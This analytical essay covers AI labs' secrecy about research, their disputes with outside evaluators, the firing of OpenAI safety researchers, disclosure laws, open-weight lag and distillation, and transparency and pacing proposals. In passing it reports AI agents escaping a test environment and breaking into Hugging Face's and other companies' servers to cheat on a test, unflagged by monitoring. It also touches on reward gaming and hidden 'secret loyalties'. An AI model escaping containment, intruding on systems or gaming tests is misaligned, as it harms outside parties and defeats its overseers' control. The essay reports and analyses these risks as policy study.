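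DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the wider field. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, CEO of Iris.ai, which builds AI for science, was unconvinced. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), she found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project as important as AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, as readily under the new rules.

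Researchers who want to publish can leave, which might limit how much a lab hides. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported figures from Zeki Data, a firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two for each one who left in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with DeepMind's tighter publication rules, which his researchers think may have made the lab less attractive.

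The evidence that the rules caused the departures is weak. The five current and former employees Nolan interviewed gave other reasons, including rivals' cash offers, poor morale, and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. One former engineer complained that people who had joined a research lab suddenly had to build products. The most popular destination also counts against Hurd's explanation. A quarter of the people who left DeepMind over the previous year went to Anthropic, which had said in 2023 that it rarely published capability work. Someone who left mainly for the freedom to publish would not obviously choose Anthropic.

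### Review boards, questionnaires and sealed papers

If employees provide little check on secrecy, a lab's rules matter more. Shareholders normally have the final say over a company, and its leaders have legal duties to them. Karnofsky therefore wanted AI companies to consider other structures, such as the public benefit corporation, which gives leaders more freedom to put the public ahead of profit. He also suggested companies state in advance how they would handle hard cases, but thought these commitments should generally not be binding, because nobody can predict the future in enough detail.

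Karnofsky called for internal processes to decide what to publish but did not specify their design. Wasil and colleagues proposed three such processes, borrowing from biology, computer security, nuclear technology and other fields.

One proposal is a review board for catastrophic risk, with at least one member from each of a lab's technical safety, governance and security teams. Members would approve most papers after reading the abstract. They would study the rest and recommend that the lab's leaders publish the paper, withhold it or remove parts of it. Wasil and colleagues expected three to ten full reviews at the rate labs were then publishing, so the work would be manageable.

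Such a board could stop a research team from publishing something dangerous that nobody with the relevant expertise had read. It would do much less to stop leaders from hiding a paper for profit. Its members are employees, it considers the company's interests as well as catastrophic risk, and each lab decides whether the board's recommendations are binding. Wasil and colleagues worry that a member who advises against a release the leaders want could face retaliation. A member who objects to withholding a paper the leaders want kept secret could face it too. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an outside organisation might eventually run the board.

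Publishing the board's discussions would let outsiders check its reasons, but might make members less frank. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee that found evidence that publishing detailed transcripts discouraged dissent. A board could reduce that risk by publishing its conclusion and main reasons without saying who argued for what.

Another proposal is for researchers to complete a questionnaire before a major release. They would estimate how the release would affect the race between labs and how much it would benefit incautious actors. They would also suppose that the release had caused a catastrophe and describe what might have happened. In one useful question, they imagine that another group released the work and their own lab did not have it. If the news would make it easier for them to build powerful AI, or pressure them to move faster, publishing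 the work would probably do the same to their rivals.

The questionnaire makes risks harder to overlook and leaves a written record. Wasil and colleagues warn that researchers may treat it as a formality or use it to rationalise a decision they have already made. Its questions also cover the benefits of sharing the work but not what the company would gain by withholding it, which is a gap that matters for commercial secrecy. A lab could easily add Karnofsky's question.

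The third proposal would let researchers claim credit for dual-use discoveries they withhold. They would write a paper, time-stamp it and store it in an encrypted private repository, with a short statement of why they had not published it. If another team published a sufficiently similar finding, the lab would release both. Robert Hooke did something similar in the seventeenth century when he published his law of springs as an anagram, which established his priority without revealing the law.

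This arrangement removes one motive for publishing dangerous work, since researchers can prove they were first without revealing what they found. They may still have to share citations with the team that published. It is also the best of the three arrangements at exposing false claims about safety, because once the paper is out, anyone can compare it with the lab's original reason for secrecy.

But the lab chooses what goes into the repository and may itself judge whether another paper is similar enough. If nobody else makes the discovery, the lab may publish after a set time but does not have to. Embarrassing results are especially likely to stay hidden, because other teams cannot rediscover a flaw in a model they have no access to. Wasil and colleagues point out that a lab can reverse a decision to withhold but not a decision to publish. This is a good reason to delay when in doubt, but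 a lab could give the same reason for keeping any secret indefinitely.

### Who counts as a trusted party?

Sharing a finding with a few outsiders avoids some of these problems, because they can check the company's reasons, but it also makes leaks more likely. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 99.5% chance of keeping it, independently of the others. The chance of a leak is 39% if 100 people know (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) and 92% if 500 do. (Wasil and colleagues, who use this example, give 60% for 100 people, but that is roughly the chance that nothing leaks.) Labs therefore have a legitimate reason to limit what they share with outsiders, which makes it harder to tell when they are using the risk of leaks as an excuse.

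Labs and their outside evaluators argued over who decides what a lab withholds in the autumn of 2026. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. Both labs had offered to let evaluators work inside their companies. A letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton responded with a list of conditions, as The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported.

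Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said that both labs had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The labs feared that evaluators working inside the company could take secrets to rivals. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that until at least October 5 both labs wanted strict control, and that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

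Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

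The labs and evaluators also discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working inside two labs at once. These measures would address the fear of leaks without letting a lab change an evaluator's conclusions, though people may speak less freely to an evaluator with a colleague watching. A lab with the right to sign off on reports could change those conclusions, and a new evaluation firm that hopes for more work has a reason not to argue. Removing confidential details can also do harm. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. Under OpenAI's rule, readers at least learn that something important may be missing. A better arrangement would let someone independent of both sides see the full report and decide which cuts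 are justified.

Labs also choose their evaluators. Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic also declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). A lab that decides who counts as a trusted party can avoid the evaluators most likely to criticise it.

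### The firings at OpenAI

Employees who talk to evaluators face a similar problem. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company did not say what information was involved (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

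The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident it disclosed in July, in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a testing ground and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development platform. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

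The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. A lab that shares information selectively has to be able to discipline people who disclose too much, and Karnofsky himself advised labs to consider the risk of leaks when hiring. But the same power lets a lab punish someone for telling an evaluator something unwelcome. OpenAI had chosen to trust METR, so the dispute was apparently about how much OpenAI's staff could tell a trusted party, and in what way. Labs could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing with each evaluator, before an investigation begins, on what employees may say without permission.

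### What the law discourages and what it requires

Antitrust law matters when a lab shares information with a competitor, because it forbids rivals to collude at their customers' expense. Karnofsky saw a need for legal frameworks that would let competitors share safety information. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed creating an industry standards body, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*.

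In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued those three companies and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the antitrust experts the Chamber consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

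The lawsuit is about slowing down, which could leave customers with worse products. Telling a competitor about a dangerous flaw has no such effect, so allowing it is easier to justify. A broad exemption would have the same weakness as a lab's private judgement, because companies could use talks about safety to protect their profits. Guidance that listed the kinds of test results and incident reports that rivals may exchange would make this harder.

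Disclosure laws take some decisions away from labs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers from retaliation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, explains that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

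Companies have the most reason to hide incidents, so a legal duty to report them is more useful than a promise. But both laws let labs withhold most of their research. For instance, a paper showing that Gemini did worse than a competitor's model would probably not count as an incident in either state.

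## Does withholding hold rivals back, and would openness be safer?

Nobody outside the labs can directly measure how much time secrecy has gained them. The closest substitute is how long followers take to match the leaders' results. Researchers usually measure this lag with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because several of the companies trying to catch up with the leading American labs release their models this way.

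On the latest figures, open-weight models are about three months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on December 3, 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grew by a day every day after that because nobody released a better open model. A figure for a single day therefore depends heavily on who last released a model. The research group Epoch AI avoided this problem by averaging the lag over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and found that it was four months, slightly more than the three months it had found for 2023 to October 2025. Epoch counted an open model as level with a closed one if the closed one was not significantly better. Under a stricter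 rule that required the open model to score higher, the lag was six months.

The true gap may be larger. Epoch AI notes that the leading labs do not release all their best models, and that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public tests. The gap also varies by ability. In October 2026, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

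The leading labs are nearly level with one another. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. A cautious lab in this group is months ahead of the open-weight developers but has little or no lead over its closed competitors, at least in released models.

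These figures measure a lab's whole lead, and secrecy accounts for only part of it. Chinese developers also have less access to advanced chips, which would hold them back even if American labs published everything. Secrecy might account for three months of a four-month gap, or for almost none of it.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's o1 gives a better view of how a secret method spreads. OpenAI released a preview of the model, which reasons at length before it answers, on September 12, 2024. It said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, but it did not publish the method and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, with the weights and a paper describing its training. Raschka puts R1 at 130 days behind the frontier when it came out, exactly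 the time between the two releases. A newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

Withholding the method therefore protected OpenAI's lead for a little over four months at most. But OpenAI had already announced that the approach worked and roughly what it was, which is the kind of hint Bostrom calls an idea hazard, so we can infer little from this case about what would have happened if OpenAI had said nothing. Secrecy can also end for everyone at once when one developer publishes the method. After DeepSeek published its paper, other developers no longer needed to work out the method for themselves.

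Some ideas may also be so easy to discover that nobody can keep them secret for long. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives an earlier example in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). Within two months of OpenAI's release of GPT-3, several people had independently found that the model could reason in steps if prompted to.

### What customers can learn from answers

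A competitor can also learn from a model by using it. In distillation, developers collect a strong "teacher" model's answers and train a weaker "student" model on them. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), includes an example. In November 2024, two months after the preview of o1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that they had selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because developers could use the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

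In September 2026, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to AsiaOne. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output for building competitors. When American officials raised the matter in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft.

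Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. AsiaOne's account includes no figures from either side to support its view. Each side also has a reason to prefer its own answer, since Washington wants to restrict China's access to American technology and Chinese developers want credit for their work.

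Distillation probably helps a follower stay close more than it helps it take the lead. It can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and the follower still needs computing power. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Still, a lab that publishes no papers can lose part of its lead by selling its model's answers. Karnofsky's 2023 advice treated product launches mainly as a source of hype, and distillation gives labs a second reason to review them as carefully as papers.

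### Are a few months enough?

A supporter of Karnofsky's norm can accept all these figures and reply that a few months may be enough for a cautious lab. In the invented example of a lab with a nine-month lead, losing four months determined whether it could finish its safety work. A real lab four months ahead could fit in three months of safety work, though not six, as long as all the developers close behind it were willing to do the same.

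Defenders outside the lab can also use the delay. If open-weight models trail closed ones by six or seven months in cybersecurity, software companies have about that long before anyone can download a model with skills similar to a new closed model's. They can use that time to fix the flaws the closed model can find, but only if the lab tells them about the flaws or lets them use the model. The delay also doesn't improve safety if the lab uses it to build the next system faster.

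### Christiano's case for describing what models can do

Christiano opposes much of this secrecy. He wrote his post at the request of ARC Evals, an evaluation group he had helped start that later became METR. He argued that the group should publish more about the abilities and limits of existing models, including test results, the tasks used in the tests, and small improvements in AI agent design when these were hard to separate from the results.

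He gives three ways better understanding makes people safer. Developers who underestimate their own systems spend too little on precautions such as security. Governments respond to AI largely according to what they think it can do. Even a careful developer can fail if it wrongly believes, for example, that its model can't tell a test from real use. He thought realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

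Publishing might also speed up AI development, but Christiano expected some of that time to come back. If investors put money into an area early, they pick the easy improvements sooner and leave fewer for later. His guess for language-model agents was that each day of acceleration in 2023 would return half a day later on. Let *r* be the number of days returned and *v* the value of a later day relative to a day now. The acceleration does no net harm if

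*r* × *v* ≥ 1.

He guessed that an extra day for technical safety work would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful, so with *r* = 0.5 and *v* = 2 the trade breaks even. He considered anything from 0 to 0.9 reasonable for *r*. The acceleration would be a clear benefit at 0.9 and a clear loss at 0.2.

He also thought that information about capabilities speeds up progress less than people fear. The people pushing hardest already knew the models well and were short of chips, money and trained staff, while outsiders had much more to learn. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration.

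Karnofsky's claim that hype misinforms is the best reply to Christiano, because outsiders may learn only that AI is powerful. But the claim applies more to a flashy demo than to a careful account of where a model succeeds and fails, which is mostly what Christiano wanted to publish. A lab could partly satisfy both men by publishing test results without a launch event.

Christiano was relaxed about faster progress on agents partly because he thought they might become as useful as people before they seriously gamed their rewards. That now looks wrong. According to Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026), the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so to cheat on an internal test. OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test, and its monitoring did not flag what the agents were doing. The incident weakens Christiano's case for not worrying about faster progress,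 but it supports his warning about developers who underestimate their own systems.

### Models that stay inside the lab

A lab that keeps a model to itself prevents distillation, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the model. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the stronger models could be released safely. People at both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all.

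Keeping a model internal is not obviously safer than releasing it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased models. Gioino reports that Anthropic's models broke into three companies' systems during tests that Anthropic ran without the monitoring it applies to its released models. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that labs often do little safety testing on models before using them internally, and that the tests they publish may not reflect how they use the models. "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models," he said, according to Gioino. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

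Secrecy can also keep information from the people who should oversee a project without keeping it from rivals. The US government hid the Manhattan Project from most of Congress, while Soviet spies learned a great deal about it. A lab might similarly hide a dangerous system from voters and legislators but not from a hostile government.

The case for secrecy extends Karnofsky's worry about demos to systems that nobody outside the lab has seen. If only careful labs disclosed what they had, they would inform the careless ones and learn nothing in return. But outsiders can check a model without its developer publishing anything about how it works. A lab could let evaluators test each model before its own staff use it widely, though this would be a weak check if the lab could edit their findings. A lab can also gain commercially by using its best model to speed up its own research while competitors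 go without it. Declining to release a model is therefore poor evidence of caution unless the lab restricts its own use too.

### Does secrecy concentrate power?

When a lab keeps its best model to itself, it alone decides what the model does and for whom. Supporters of open-weight models want many people to be able to run powerful AI so that no company or government can monopolise it. The catch-up figures give this view some support, since a leader that others match within months has only a temporary advantage.

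That may change if progress speeds up. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, points out in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) that when progress is fast enough, a small initial lead can quickly become an overwhelming advantage. An open model that lagged by four months could then arrive after the leader had secured its position, too late to restore the balance.

A serious drawback of open weights is that they give the system to careless and malicious users along with everyone else, and no developer can recall them. They also may not reveal what Cotra calls secret loyalties. She worries that a company could train a model to serve the company's interests while governments and armies came to depend on it. Such a loyalty could be hard to find in the weights, which are a huge collection of numbers. It would be much harder to hide from people who could see how the company trained the model.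 The fear of concentrated power is therefore partly a reason to open up research, which a lab could do without releasing its weights.

### Total research transparency

*Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would open up AI research but keep model weights locked. The group, known for its *AI 2027* scenario, proposes that the United States and China jointly regulate the most advanced AI, so that both can take time to work on safety without fearing that the other will race ahead. To decide on the rules, they would let each other see all AI research, then discuss whatever worried them and perhaps ban it.

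The group calls this total research transparency. As Cotra explains it, anyone could see roughly what any AI researcher can see, including training code, model designs and curves showing how performance grows with scale. Anyone could also run any experiment a researcher can run, including further training of a model. The weights would stay secret, even from the researchers, who could experiment on a model but not copy it. Customer data would also stay private.

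Cotra's support for the idea comes from her work on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, for which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta answered questions about the risk of losing control of their systems. METR had to show an obvious link between each question and that risk. For example, it could ask whether a company's models reasoned in a form that people can't read, and all four companies said no. But METR couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, so it had little chance of finding dangers it had not already thought of. The companies also decided what to redact. For months only a small group at METR could discuss all the information, and when others joined in, they raised considerations that the group had missed.

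With total transparency, scientists would not have to predict which facts will turn out to matter. Rules would also be easier to enforce. Researchers at competing companies have the expertise and a strong incentive to point out violations, and could do so as they happened. Regulators would not need to define every borderline case in advance.

But Cotra calls it "a very tall order". Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up enormously valuable intellectual property, and the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, which is what METR is trying to build. Her assessment is more credible because she thinks the broader system would be better, even though it would make her own organisation's work less necessary.

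*Plan A* and Karnofsky agree about model weights but disagree about capability insights, which Karnofsky would keep from incautious developers and *Plan A* would share with nearly everyone. Most of this disagreement comes from their different assumptions. Karnofsky assumes that a cautious lab needs a lead because nothing else stops a careless rival from going ahead. *Plan A* assumes an enforceable agreement between the United States and China, which would provide that protection instead, and openness would help each side check that the other was complying. A lab that opened its research today would lose its lead without gaining that protection.

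The order of events matters too, because nobody can take research back once others have seen it. If the agreement collapsed after a year, both countries would resume the race with the same knowledge, and neither would have much of a lead. Developers outside the agreement would also have seen the research, so the two governments would need to control the computing power required to use it.

Part of Cotra's argument does apply to Karnofsky's norm as things stand. A lab that decides case by case what to share about safety has to know which facts matter for safety. METR's experience suggests that even specialists often can't tell until they have seen the facts and discussed them with others. A lab could address this by giving a few trusted evaluators broad access to its research without first asking them to justify each request.

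### Publishing capability figures to slow the race

Two leading labs have recently published information they would normally keep secret. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. If a model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight, its perplexity, a related measure, is 8, and its loss is the natural logarithm of 8, or about 2.08. Lower values of both measures mean better predictions.

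Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on this measure, and wait at each limit until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He admitted in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for publishing the figures "at a real cost to itself".

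Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded twelve days later. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan wrote that labs rarely share such data and that he was "responding in kind". He aims to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight.

This fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms can slow down together only if each can see what the other is doing. A loss curve also reveals less than a paper would, because it shows how good a lab's models are without explaining how the lab made them. But it is still news about capabilities, so Karnofsky's worry about such news applies. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a remarkable acceleration in OpenAI's curve over the past year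 or so. A developer with no interest in limits might see that curve and decide to speed up.

Pretraining loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, yet scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. A limit on loss could therefore push labs to do more reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to game their rewards.

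Labs could cheat as well. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to text containing a Z. An auditor would easily spot this trick but might miss subtler ones, so Larsen and colleagues want auditors to have access to a lab's training methods and data. Labs would then have to disclose more than the published curves, though the rest could go to the auditors alone.

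Larsen and colleagues support the proposal despite these problems, but they warn that a limit on loss would still let labs discover better training methods without using them. These methods would accumulate, and a developer that stole them could advance very quickly. Unless the labs also agreed to limit that research, they would have to guard their methods more closely while publishing how capable their models were.
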